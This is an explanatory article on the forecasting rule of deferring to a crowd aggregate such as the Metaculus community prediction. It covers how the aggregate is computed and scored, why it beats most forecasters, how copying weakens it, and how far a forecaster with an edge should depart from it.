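# Deferring to the Community Forecast Unless You Have an Edge

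## What the advice says and which forecast it refers to

Deferring to the community forecast is a rule of thumb in probabilistic forecasting. A forecaster who follows it starts from the probability that a crowd of forecasters has already produced and moves away from it only with information or skill that the crowd lacks. The rule applies wherever a website combines many people's views of a future event into one published number. On Metaculus, for example, users give probabilities for questions with checkable answers, such as whether Brent crude will pass $140 a barrel by a certain date, and the site scores them once the answer is known. Trading on prediction markets produces a similar number.

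An *aggregate* is any single forecast that combines many people's forecasts, including a market price. The *community prediction* is the aggregate that Metaculus displays. A forecaster has an *edge* when information or skill lets them improve accuracy, on average, by departing from the aggregate. If a forecaster works out 55% alone, then sees a community prediction of 30% and submits 33%, their *independent forecast* is 55% and their *final forecast* is 33%. The advice applies only to the final forecast.

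Pablo Stafforini, who ranked 14th on Metaculus at the time, described in a 2020 interview how he used the rule. Each evening he worked through the questions due for an update, usually five to ten. One day he logged 52 minutes on about ten questions, a pace he compared to blitz chess. His main decision on each question was how far to defer to the community. Quite often he deferred almost completely, because he had no time for the research that would convince him his own opinion was worth more. He said he would defer less if his constraints were looser. When a backlog built up, he reproduced the community's distribution in a forecasting tool. If he departed from the community's forecast and the community turned out to be right, he might trust that kind of reasoning a little less the next time.

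Stafforini used deference to allocate his limited time, but it can also be a way to earn points. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) includes an estimate by one of its authors, a top-50 Metaculus forecaster, that a newcomer who copied the community median without any thought could reach the top 100 within a few months. This suggests that the median was a good forecast, though it might not remain one if many forecasters copied it.

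### How Metaculus computes the community prediction

Metaculus keeps only each person's latest forecast and numbers these from 1 (the oldest) to N (the newest). Forecast n gets a weight proportional to $e^{\sqrt{n}}$. On a yes-or-no question, the community prediction is the weighted median. This is the forecast at which the running total of weights, added from the lowest forecast to the highest, passes half of the total weight.

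Suppose five people have forecast, each more optimistic than the last.

| Order of arrival | Forecast | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (oldest) | 20% | 2.7 |
| 2 | 30% | 4.1 |
| 3 | 40% | 5.7 |
| 4 | 60% | 7.4 |
| 5 (newest) | 70% | 9.4 |

The weights add up to about 29.2, so the halfway mark is 14.6. The three lowest forecasts have a combined weight of only 12.5, and the fourth takes the total past halfway. The community prediction is therefore 60%, whereas an unweighted median would be 40%. If the first forecaster then reaffirms the old 20%, that forecast becomes the newest and gets the largest weight. The others each move down one place, and the community prediction drops to 40% even though nobody has changed their forecast.

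Single forecasts matter much less in a larger crowd. Metaculus's rule of thumb is that about √N people need to forecast or update before the community forecast changes substantially, so about ten in a crowd of a hundred. The formula supports this, since the newest ten of a hundred forecasts hold about 43% of the weight and the newest thirteen hold more than half. A forecast's weight depends on how recent it is relative to the others. A Metaculus employee points out in *wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* that its age in days doesn't affect its weight, so the "newest" forecasts on a neglected question may be months old. One forecaster admits in *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* that he is slow to update, especially on questions he seldom follows.

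Metaculus also limits staleness by having each forecast lapse by default once 10% of the question's lifetime has passed, unless its owner updates or reaffirms it. On a ten-year question, a forecast can still stand for a year. Metaculus announced changes to this feature in June 2025.

Recency weights made the median forecast more accurate in a test on 899 resolved Metaculus questions. Sevilla (2021), in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, compared ways of combining forecasts and found that the recency-weighted median had an average Brier score of 0.121, compared with 0.134 for the unweighted median. The Brier score, defined below, measures error, so lower is better.

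Questions about a quantity or a date need a different method, because each forecaster submits a whole probability distribution. Metaculus averages the distributions, again with more weight on recent ones. *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (2024) gives the general form for M forecasters:

$$f(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \pi_m f_m(x)$$

where $f_m$ is one person's distribution and $\pi_m$ that person's weight, the weights adding up to 1. That study set all the weights equal. If one of two equally weighted forecasters gives a 10% chance to more than 1,000 cases and the other gives 50%, the combined distribution gives 30%. Two camps with very different expectations can leave it with two humps, and the single "median" on the page may then fall at a value that hardly anyone thinks likely.

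By default, the Metaculus community prediction excludes bots, which are AI systems that submit forecasts without human help on each question. In a question group, where several related outcomes share a page, Metaculus computes each median separately, so the medians need not add up to 100% even when only one outcome can occur. Someone who copies all of them can end up with forecasts that contradict each other.

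Older writing also refers to the "Metaculus prediction", a separate aggregate that gave more weight to forecasters with better records. Metaculus retired it in November 2024. On questions that resolved in 2021, the two performed almost equally, with Brier scores of 0.107 for the Metaculus prediction and 0.108 for the community prediction. Metaculus now labels the community prediction "recency_weighted" in the site's data interface.

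### Market prices

A prediction market typically sells a share that pays one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it does not. If the price is 60 cents, anyone who puts the chance at 70% expects to make ten cents by buying, and such purchases push the price up. The price therefore works as a rough probability. Traders stake money on their opinions (play money on some sites), and a trader with strong evidence can stake more. Metaculus users cannot do this, because each has one forecast however sure they are. *Metaculus and medians* criticizes this limit because the median hides the outliers who would have liked to stake more on their forecasts.

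The market price has its own distortions. If trading costs three cents a share, a trader who puts the probability at 62% gains nothing by correcting a price of 60 cents, so small errors can persist. If the question resolves years from now, the trader must also tie up money that could earn interest elsewhere. In a thinly traded market, the last price may come from a handful of small orders, and one large order can shift it a long way. In that case, the gap between the best offers to buy and sell and the amount of money behind those offers are a better guide to the price's reliability than its apparent precision.

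### How forecasters keep score

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no:

$$\text{Brier} = (p - o)^2$$

A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25, so 0.25 is a useful baseline for a forecaster who knows nothing.

Metaculus builds its scores on the logarithm instead. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines the log score as the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

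$$\text{log score} = \ln P(\text{outcome})$$

Under the log score, where higher is better and 0 is perfect, the same 80% forecast scores −0.22 on a yes and −1.61 on a no. The log score penalizes misplaced certainty much more heavily. Moving from 99% to 99.9% raises the score by 0.009 if the forecaster is right and lowers it by 2.3 if the forecaster is wrong. Both rules are *proper*, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe.

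The peer score compares a forecaster with everyone else on the question. It is the average gap between that forecaster's log score and the log scores of the N others, multiplied by 100:

$$\text{peer score} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\ln p - \ln p_i\right)$$

Each p in the formula is the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. If three forecasters give 80%, 60% and 20% on a question that resolves yes, their peer scores are +83.7, +40.5 and −124.2. Peer scores on a question always add up to zero.

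A fourth forecaster who copies the plain median of the other three, 60%, scores +27 if the answer is yes and exactly 0 if it is no, so copying cannot lose in this example. Copying can lose in other cases, but Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* says the community prediction usually has a positive peer score because it is better than most of the forecasts that go into it. Many tournaments hide the community prediction for a substantial opening period so that entrants cannot get decent scores by copying it.

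Copying the community forecast once is a weaker strategy than updating the copy whenever the forecast changes. Metaculus averages scores over the whole time a question is open, so an outdated copy continues to affect the score.

### The aggregate as a prior

In Bayesian terms the advice treats the aggregate as a prior, the probability a person holds before weighing a new piece of evidence. The update is simplest in odds:

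$$\text{final odds} = \text{aggregate odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the answer is yes than if it is no. With the community at 30%, the odds are 3 to 7. Evidence that is twice as probable if the answer is yes doubles the odds to 6 to 7, or 46%. A forecaster with nothing to add has a ratio of 1 and keeps the community's forecast, which is the same as deferring. The evidence has to be new to the crowd. If most of the other forecasters have read the same article, the 30% already reflects it, and doubling the odds counts it twice.

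A forecaster without a crowd has to find a prior elsewhere. This happens on Metaculus too, since the site hides the community prediction for a while after every question opens. One standard tool, which Stafforini said he relied on constantly, is Laplace's rule of succession. If something has happened s times in n trials, the rule puts the chance that it happens next time at

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

An event that has not occurred in any of the last ten years gets 1/12, about 8%, for the coming year.

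A cruder prior ignores the content of the question. In 2020 the forecaster Linch Zhang noted that about 29% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus had resolved yes, and suggested 29% as a starting point when a forecaster knows nothing about a question. He acknowledged that adding a "not" to the question changes the prior to 71%. The share also varies. Aguirre counted 54% resolving yes between March and July of that year, when many questions were about covid. In Sevilla's 899 questions it was 36%, and a constant forecast of 36% would have scored 0.230, barely better than answering 50% every time. Even that score overstates how well the method would have done, because nobody knew the 36% in advance.

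Vasco Grilo put such priors up against Metaculus in April 2023. For each of 1,372 yes-or-no questions he applied Laplace's rule to the already resolved questions that shared a category with it, and held the resulting probability constant until the question closed. In a second version the probability slid steadily towards 0 or 1, whichever was nearer, on the theory that uncertainty shrinks as the deadline approaches. He took the scores for the two Metaculus aggregates from the site's own track record, which covered a somewhat larger set of 1,735 questions. These are the average Brier scores over the questions' lifetimes:

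| Forecast | All questions | AI questions |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule, constant | 0.247 | 0.248 |
| Laplace's rule, sliding to 0 or 1 | 0.291 | 0.285 |
| Community prediction | 0.127 | 0.210 |
| Metaculus prediction (since retired) | 0.122 | 0.160 |

Across all questions, the community prediction had about half the error of the better Laplace version, which did no better than always predicting 50%. The comparison slightly favors the community, because the Laplace forecast was fixed on the day a question appeared, while the community could follow the news until the question closed. But the community prediction already scored 0.160 a tenth of the way through a question's lifetime, so it had most of its advantage early.

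The AI column gives less support for deferring. A person would score 0.210 by answering 54% to everything that went on to happen and 46% to everything that did not. The sample is small, with 64 questions for the two Metaculus aggregates, and a cluster of unlucky results could change the score considerably. Still, the community prediction's score on those questions was much closer to that of Laplace's rule than to its own score on other topics, and the version that gave proven forecasters more weight beat it by 0.05.

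## Why the aggregate beats most forecasters, and how copying weakens it

Part of the community prediction's accuracy comes from arithmetic. The average of a set of forecasts always has a smaller squared error than the forecasts themselves have on average, unless they are all the same. Let N people give probabilities $p_1$ to $p_N$ with mean $\bar p$, and let the outcome o be 1 or 0. Each person's error splits into their distance from the crowd and the crowd's distance from the outcome:

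$$p_i - o = (p_i - \bar p) + (\bar p - o)$$

Now square both sides and average over everyone. The cross term contains the average of $p_i - \bar p$, which is zero, so it drops out. Rearranging gives

$$(\bar p - o)^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o)^2 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - \bar p)^2$$

The Brier score of the crowd's mean forecast equals the members' average Brier score minus the variance of their forecasts. Suppose three people forecast 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the event happens. They score 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, an average of 0.117. The mean forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09, which is 0.117 minus the variance of 0.027.

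The forecaster at 0.9 still did much better than the crowd. The identity guarantees that the crowd beats its average member, but on a single question the best score goes to whoever gave the actual outcome the highest probability. The crowd rises in the ranking over many questions. If the same three people repeat their forecasts on ten questions and seven resolve yes, the two outer forecasters average 0.25 each and the crowd averages 0.21, even though one or the other beat it on every question. But if nine of the ten resolve yes, the forecaster at 0.9 averages 0.09 and the crowd 0.13. Averaging cancels errors in opposite directions but doesn't remove a bias that the forecasters share.

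The community prediction on yes-or-no questions is a median, so the identity applies to it only loosely. But *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) explains that a median is always at least as close to the truth as half of the crowd's forecasts. The truth lies on one side of the median, and every forecast on the other side is further away than the median is.

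### Why copying the mean cannot lose

A forecaster who copies the mean of everyone else's probabilities never gets a negative peer score. The peer score compares the logarithm of the copier's probability with the average logarithm of the others', and the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. This holds for both outcomes, because the mean probability of "no" is one minus the mean probability of "yes". If the others are at 80%, 60% and 20%, the copier submits 53.3% and scores about +15 whether the outcome is "yes" or "no".

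The guarantee doesn't hold for copying a median. If the others are at 90%, 90% and 10%, the median is 90%, and a copier scores +73 if the answer is yes and −73 if it is no. Copying the mean, 63.3%, would have scored +38 for yes and +57 for no. Copying the community prediction still tends to earn a positive score, because Metaculus crowds usually favor the correct answer.

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, proved a more general result. For common proper scoring rules, including Brier and log, one way of combining forecasts beats a randomly chosen expert by the same margin whatever the outcome, and no other method guarantees as large a margin. That method is the ordinary mean for the Brier score and, for the log score, the geometric mean of the experts' probabilities for each outcome, rescaled so that the results add up to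 100%. In their example, three weather models put the chance of a hurricane hitting Miami at 10%, 25% and 70%, which gives an ordinary mean of 35% and a rescaled geometric mean of about 31%.

### From Galton's ox to forecasting tournaments

The best-known demonstration is a contest to guess the weight of an ox at a livestock show in Plymouth, which the statistician Francis Galton analyzed in 1907. *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition* (2014) reports his figures. The middle guess was 1,207 pounds, 0.8% more than the ox's dressed weight of 1,198 pounds. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* reports that the mean had no error, but also criticizes how much of the case for crowds rests on anecdotes like this one.

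Better evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research program that had thousands of volunteers forecast geopolitical events for a US intelligence tournament in the 2010s. Its researchers found that average forecasts were too close to 50%, and that pushing them towards 0% or 100%, which is called *extremising*, made them more accurate. Suppose two people both start at 50%, and each then finds a different piece of evidence that is 7/3 times as likely if the answer is yes than if it is no. Both forecast 70%, so their average is 70%. Someone who had both pieces would have odds of 49 to 9, or 84%.

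Satopää and colleagues (2014), in *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model*, put the correction into a formula with a single adjustable number, a:

$$\text{extremised odds} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{a/N}$$

With a = 1 this is the geometric mean of the odds, and larger values of a push the forecast further from 50%. In the two-person example, a = 2 gives the 84%. In a test on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people, the method beat several widely used alternatives.

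Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, separated two causes of the excess caution. First, the probability scale has ends. Someone who should say 98% can err upwards by only 2 points but downwards by much more, so random errors pull the mean, but not the median, towards 50%. Second, forecasters hedge because they know they are missing information, which affects the median too. When everyone hedges for that reason, the crowd is less confident than its pooled information warrants.

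The right amount of extremising depends on how much the members' evidence overlaps. If both people in the example had found the same piece of evidence, the correct forecast would be 70%.

In the same project, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, randomly assigned more than 2,400 participants either to trade in a prediction market or to submit probabilities in polls, alone or in teams. Over two seasons and 261 events, market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the polls. But team polls beat the market, especially early in long-running questions, when the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to forecasters with good records, then recalibrated the result. So the method of aggregation can matter as much as the choice between a market and a poll. Of these adjustments, Metaculus's median includes only the extra weight on recent forecasts.

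The community prediction has still done well against the forecasters who supply it. Metaculus reported in 2025 that the aggregate had an average peer score of 12.9 and had ranked in the top ten on the site's leaderboard over every two-year period since 2016. A peer score of 12.9 means giving the actual outcome roughly 14% more probability than the other forecasters typically did. A few individuals may have finished ahead of the aggregate in any given period, partly through luck. When Metaculus first tried ranking users by average peer score, the leaders had forecast fewer than five questions. The site now adds zeros to shorter records to bring them up to 40 questions.

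### Can a few good forecasters replace the crowd?

If the crowd's worse members only add noise, a small group of its best members should beat it. Nikos Bosse, a Metaculus employee, tested this on 1,033 resolved yes-or-no questions with at least 50 forecasters each. For each question, he ranked the participants by the reputation they had before it opened and selected the top 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30. He then used Brier scores to compare the recency-weighted medians of this group and of everyone else with the full community prediction.

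As a group, the best five forecasters did worse on average than the rest of the crowd. The best ten beat the rest on questions with few forecasters but lost on questions with many. The best 30 beat the rest on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters, but always lost above 200. None of these groups clearly beat the full crowd, and on questions with at least 100 forecasters they did worse on average than the full crowd.

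Removing the good forecasters always made the crowd less accurate. To Bosse's surprise, removing the *worst* 5 to 30 also made it slightly less accurate. The retired Metaculus prediction, which weighted everyone by past record and extremised the result, usually performed best.

The reputation score is a weak point of the study because it mixed participation with accuracy and started every newcomer at −0.5, so the "worst" forecasters may just have been new. Larger groups also benefited from recency, since Bosse scored forecasts over a question's whole lifetime. A crowd of 200 constantly produces new forecasts, while five experts may not update theirs for months. One reader suggested that this could explain the entire result, and Bosse agreed that it probably explained a sizable part. The sample also shrinks quickly as the minimum number of forecasters rises, from 1,033 questions at 50 forecasters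 to 175 at 200 and 27 at 600. Another reader cited a 2014 study of 90 data sets by Mannes and colleagues, in which small selected crowds did slightly better than full ones.

Bosse's results therefore apply to casual forecasters selected from a Metaculus crowd after the fact. They do not show how well a paid team would do if its members had to update regularly, or how well a group of superforecasters, whose skill persists from year to year, would do.

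Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research group Rethink Priorities, studied how much a larger crowd improves the forecast. He followed 163 Metaculus questions as forecasters joined. The median's Brier score fell from 0.236 with two forecasters to 0.197 with eight and 0.179 with 32, though some of that improvement came from news that broke in the meantime. Across a larger set of 626 questions, each doubling of the crowd was associated with a 0.012 lower Brier score, but the uncertainty range for that difference included zero.

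Diminishing returns are what one would expect if people's errors overlap. If every forecaster's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the error of the mean has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}\right)$$

With ρ = 0.2, ten forecasters cut the variance to 28% of one person's. A hundred cut it to 21%, and no crowd can get below 20%. Anything that raises ρ raises that floor, and copying raises ρ directly. Extra members can also reduce accuracy if they are bad enough. In spring 2026, Metaculus found that teams of bots became less accurate once they grew beyond about ten.

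### What copying removes

Copying is tempting because it makes the copiers more accurate on average. If the forecasters at 0.5 and 0.9 both move to the crowd's 0.7, the members' average Brier score falls from 0.117 to 0.09. The variance falls from 0.027 to zero, and the crowd's own score stays at 0.09. No information is lost here because everyone made an independent forecast first, but information is lost when people copy instead of making their own forecast.

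Suppose the community forecast is 60% and ten people forecast in turn, each with a separate piece of evidence that is 0.8 times as likely if the answer is yes as if it is no. One such piece moves 60% only to 55%, so each person decides the change isn't worth the trouble and submits 60%. If each had instead applied their evidence to the previous person's forecast, the tenth forecast would have been 14%. Each decision to defer was sensible, but together they leave the community forecast 46 points higher than the combined evidence supports.

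Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, produced this kind of loss in the laboratory. They asked 144 participants to estimate factual quantities five times each. Between rounds, some saw the average of their group's answers, some saw every individual answer, and a control group saw nothing. The answers of participants who saw others' estimates moved closer together, but the group's collective error did not improve. The truth more often fell at the edge of the narrowed range of answers or outside it, yet participants became more confident. An outsider would have been wrong to treat their agreement as a sign of reliability.

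Da and Huang (2020), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, found a similar effect among people with a forecasting record to protect. They studied Estimize, a website where users predict company earnings, and tracked how much each user viewed others' forecasts before submitting their own. Users who viewed more put less weight on their private information, which made their individual forecasts more accurate but the consensus less accurate. Since people who look may differ from people who don't, the researchers also ran experiments with Estimize that hid others' forecasts for randomly chosen stocks and users. The consensus was again more accurate when forecasts were independent, and Estimize switched to a blind design in November 2015.

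The evidence from Metaculus is more mixed. If later forecasters mostly copied, the spread of forecasts should shrink as a crowd grows. Dillon found no such trend. The middle half of forecasts spanned about 22 percentage points when a question had four forecasters and 21 when it had 32. This rules out a large rise in copying as crowds grow, but forecasters could still be copying at a steady rate. A commenter on his analysis found that people choose the exact median unusually often, even after accounting for their preference for multiples of five.

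Those copies can affect the median. In an article for the Metaculus Journal, Bosse recomputed the community prediction without each user in turn to measure that person's contribution. Over 90% of contributions changed its Brier score by no more than 2%, but some forecasts that exactly matched the community prediction changed it by more than 10%. His explanation was that such forecasts make the median slower to move. For example, if 41 of 101 equally weighted forecasts are at exactly 60%, with 30 on either side, then 21 people have to move from 60% or above to below 60% before the median drops.

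Bosse also found that forecasts more confident than the community prediction tended to improve it and less confident ones tended to harm it, which fits the case for extremising. This analysis was exploratory, without statistical tests, and the pattern appeared only in relative scores. But it shows why a good score is a poor measure of contribution. A copier scores well without adding anything, while someone who forecasts 5% when the crowd is at 90% may score terribly and still pull the crowd in the right direction.

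Forecasters can also lose their independence by consulting the same source. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 resolved Metaculus questions to three older AI models from different companies. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found between people. He then looked for AI influence in 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022. By the following February, the community predictions had moved towards the models' forecasts, but no more than would be expected from their move towards the true outcomes. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated, and it covered a short period when few forecasters could have been relying on AI.

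### The index-fund objection and its remedies

A reader of Stafforini's interview objected that deference can be right for each forecaster and still bad for the group, and compared it to a stock market in which everybody invests only in index funds. An index fund buys the whole market at current prices, so it relies on other investors to work out what companies are worth. If nobody does that work, prices stop reflecting the companies' value.

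Stafforini replied that the problem corrects itself. People defer only while they expect the community to be more reliable than they are, so if copying makes the community forecast worse, they will go back to forming their own views. He also thought that a platform should make deference rational some of the time, because knowing when others' judgment is better than one's own is an important skill.

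The correction he describes is real but probably weak. In the example with ten pieces of evidence, a forecaster who does the work and moves from 60% to 55% expects to improve their Brier score by only 0.003, while the crowd loses about 0.21 by staying at 60% instead of reaching 14%. None of the ten forecasters can see that loss from their own evidence, and they learn that the crowd has become unreliable only after many questions have resolved, which may take years.

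Stafforini argued that if deference does become a problem, the platform should change its scoring instead of asking forecasters to defer less. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* similarly faults the rewards when forecasters can maximize their own scores without maximizing the accuracy of the whole system.

One remedy is to hide the community prediction at first. According to Metaculus' *FAQ*, this also keeps the first few forecasts from anchoring later ones. When Metaculus revised its scoring in late 2023, the default hidden period was two to three days, though some tournament questions hid the number for weeks. Under older tournament rules, the hidden period could count for half or all of a forecaster's coverage, the share of a question's life for which they had a forecast standing. Without such a rule, forecasters lose little by waiting. Metaculus scores the time before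 a person's first forecast as zero, so anyone who expects to do worse than average on their own is better off waiting for the reveal. Metaculus has considered a leaderboard that uses only the last forecast before the reveal, which would remove the incentive to wait.

The other remedy is to score people against the crowd. Metaculus's older relative score was the logarithm of the ratio of a forecast to the community median, so anyone who copied the median exactly always scored zero. In an example from Metaculus, a forecaster at 80% when the median is 40% scores ln 2, or 0.69, if the answer is yes.

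Crowd-relative scoring also has drawbacks. Because the community prediction is so hard to beat, most people had negative relative scores, and Metaculus found that this demoralized them and discouraged them from entering tournaments. That was one reason it moved to peer scores. Another problem, according to *Scoring Rules*, is that people will forecast only on questions where they think they know more than the community. Subtracting the crowd's score also does not change which forecast is best to submit, so someone who believes the community's 60% still maximizes their expected score by submitting 60%. Crowd-relative scoring removes the reward for copying, but it gives people a reason to look for new evidence only if they think they can find some.

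Stafforini suggested keeping both a ranking by total accuracy, which would measure final forecasts, and one that subtracts the community's contribution, which would come closer to measuring independent forecasts.

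## When to depart from the aggregate, and how far

A forecaster's edge over the crowd can come from recent news, a detail in the question's wording, a weakness in the crowd, or a better model of the subject. Only a record of past forecasts can show whether the edge is real.

### Where an edge comes from

Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024) reports that the economist Ezra Karger outscored all but four of 4,215 participants in a contest to forecast fifty possible events of 2023. He started from prices on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, and from the January forecasts of some of the contest's superforecasters, people who had earned that title through top accuracy in earlier tournaments. Karger entered later, so he gave the superforecasters less weight on questions where news had broken since January. On six questions, his forecast differed from the average of his two sources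 by more than 15 percentage points.

People easily overreact to news. In the winter of 2024–25, the website AI Digest surveyed people on how far AI would progress by the end of 2025. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, from 2% to about 25%. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for the end of the year was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it. The median of all the forecasts was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%.

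Reading the question closely can also help you beat the aggregate, but only if enough other forecasters have misread it. The same survey asked about RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research problems, and listed the highest possible score on each. Those scores average 1.82, yet some people forecast more than that, probably because they hadn't looked. Noticing the maximum would not have helped much against the aggregate, because the median forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13.

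A crowd can also work from old numbers. AI Digest asked forecasters to predict the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and gave a starting point of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December the total was closer to $6.4 billion. Someone who expected revenue to triple would have forecast $14 billion from the old figure and $19 billion from the new one. The actual total was $30.4 billion, so using the newer figure would have reduced the error by about a third.

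Forecasters can also improve on thin markets. In the 2023 contest, Manifold's prices, which came from about 150 traders per question, were less accurate than the median forecast of 150 randomly chosen contestants.

Entropic Thoughts' *Retrospective* describes how a better model of the subject helped its author during three months in a Metaculus tournament. On a question about a Tour de France stage, other forecasters discussed the riders and the course. The author modeled each cyclist as a random walk and calculated how often the one with the largest step on a given day is also the furthest from the start. This gave a forecast of 13%, against the community's 30%, and it scored well. On yes-or-no questions, the author averaged +0.09 relative to the community median when using a statistical model and −0.06 when relying on gut feeling.

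The author modeled only a few questions, so the +0.09 could be luck. A model can also leave out information that other forecasters have. On a question about the season's cyclone energy, the author relied on historical averages, ignored freely available expert forecasts, and scored −0.349.

### Whether skill lasts, and whether expertise helps

If good results were mostly luck, the best forecasters of one year would fall back to average the next. Barbara Mellers and colleagues tested this in the Good Judgment Project. Each year they named the top 2% of forecasters superforecasters and put them in elite teams, where they became more accurate. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that about 70% of superforecasters kept that rank the following year. If rank depended only on luck, about 2% would have. The teams may explain part of this difference, since superforecasters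 had better colleagues to learn from than other participants did.

A forecaster can have lasting skill and still not beat the aggregate. In the 2023 contest, the median superforecaster placed in the 70th percentile, while the plain average of all participants placed in the 95th and Metaculus in the 99.5th. Five of the fifteen top scorers from 2022 entered again and averaged the 88th percentile. Astral Codex Ten concludes that most winners have real skill but need luck to reach the top. Karger may be an exception, because he had come seventh the year before.

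People often say that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to classified information by 30%. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities and Yagudin, 2022), a review for the consultancy Arb, traces the figure to a study that compared the analysts' internal prediction market with the Good Judgment Project's most accurate way of combining forecasts, which the researchers picked after seeing the results. The study didn't test superforecasters alone. The winning method also used ordinary forecasters' predictions, gave more weight to people with good records, and moved the result closer to 0% or 100%. When both sides used prediction markets, they did about equally well. The best study in the review found that forecasters and health professionals were similarly accurate, and an unpublished one found that forecasters had an advantage of about 3%.

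A later comparison also found little difference in accuracy between superforecasters and domain experts. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 of them about threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions with known answers. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, while taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. Combining forecasts therefore mattered far more than choosing between superforecasters and experts. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend.

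### How far to move

Having an edge doesn't justify ignoring the crowd. A simple rule is to move a fraction w of the way from the aggregate to the independent forecast, measured in log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{final}}}{1-p_{\text{final}}} = (1-w)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{agg}}}{1-p_{\text{agg}}} + w\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{ind}}}{1-p_{\text{ind}}}$$

A forecaster who gives their independent forecast a weight of w copies the aggregate when w = 0 and ignores it when w = 1. Suppose the aggregate is 30%, the independent forecast is 60% and w is 0.25. The log-odds are −0.85 and 0.41, a gap of 1.25. Adding a quarter of that gap, 0.31, to the aggregate's log-odds gives −0.53, or about 37%.

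If the true chance is q, a forecast p has an expected Brier score of

$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

Only the first term depends on the forecast, so the forecast closer to q, the true chance, has the better expected score. Moving from 30% to 37% therefore helps only if the true chance is above their midpoint, 33.5%. Moving to 60% helps only if it is above 45%. At a true chance of 40%, moving to 37% improves the expected score by 0.009, while moving to 60% worsens it by 0.03.

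Using log-odds instead of percentage points matters most near 0% and 100%. If the aggregate is 1% and the independent forecast is 20%, the rule with w = 0.25 gives 2.2%. Moving a quarter of the way in percentage points would give almost 6%.

The best w depends on how large the two forecasts' errors are and how much they overlap. Let $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_i$ be the typical errors, in log-odds, of the aggregate and the independent forecast, and let ρ be the correlation between them. If neither forecast is biased, the squared error is smallest at

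$$w = \frac{\sigma_a^2 - \rho\,\sigma_a\sigma_i}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_i^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_a\sigma_i}$$

Someone whose errors are twice as large as the crowd's, and have a correlation of 0.2 with them, should give their own forecast a weight w of 0.14. At a correlation of 0.5, the best w is zero. So a forecaster who is worse than the crowd can still improve on it, as long as their errors aren't too strongly correlated with the crowd's.

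Forecasters can't observe these errors directly, but they can estimate w from their own record. For each question, they need the outcome, their independent forecast and the aggregate at the time. They can recompute their final forecasts with different values of w and see which would have scored best. A logistic regression does this in one step. It takes the aggregate's log-odds as a fixed starting point and predicts the outcome from the gap between the two forecasts, and the coefficient on that gap estimates w.

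Detecting an edge takes many questions because each result depends mostly on luck. Suppose the community forecast is always 30%, yours is always 60%, and the true chance is 37%. Moving from 30% to 37% improves the Brier score by 0.093 when the answer is yes and worsens it by 0.047 when it is no. The average gain is 0.005, and it takes about 760 questions for that gain to reach twice its standard error. The regression can distinguish a w of 0.25 from zero with about 175 questions, or more than 700 if the typical disagreement is half as large.

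Someone with fifty resolved questions should therefore keep w small, even if those fifty went well. They can use a higher w for a type of question they forecast unusually well, though their record on any one type will be shorter. If decisive news has just broken and the crowd hasn't reacted, it is better to multiply the aggregate's odds by the likelihood ratio of that news.

### The argument over epistemic modesty

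Philosophers and forecasters disagree about how large w should be before a forecaster has any record. In *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017), Gregory Lewis argues for a value close to zero. He compares people's judgments to readings from many instruments. A reading isn't more reliable because it is one's own, so he argues that a person should find the people most likely to be right about a subject and adopt the center of their opinion. For someone who is only as reliable as each of a hundred other forecasters, w would be about 0.01.

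Lewis wants people to keep thinking for themselves. He separates what a person believes "by my lights" from what they believe all things considered, much like the distinction between independent and final forecasts. People can share and argue for their independent view, which keeps the group informed, while acting on the final one.

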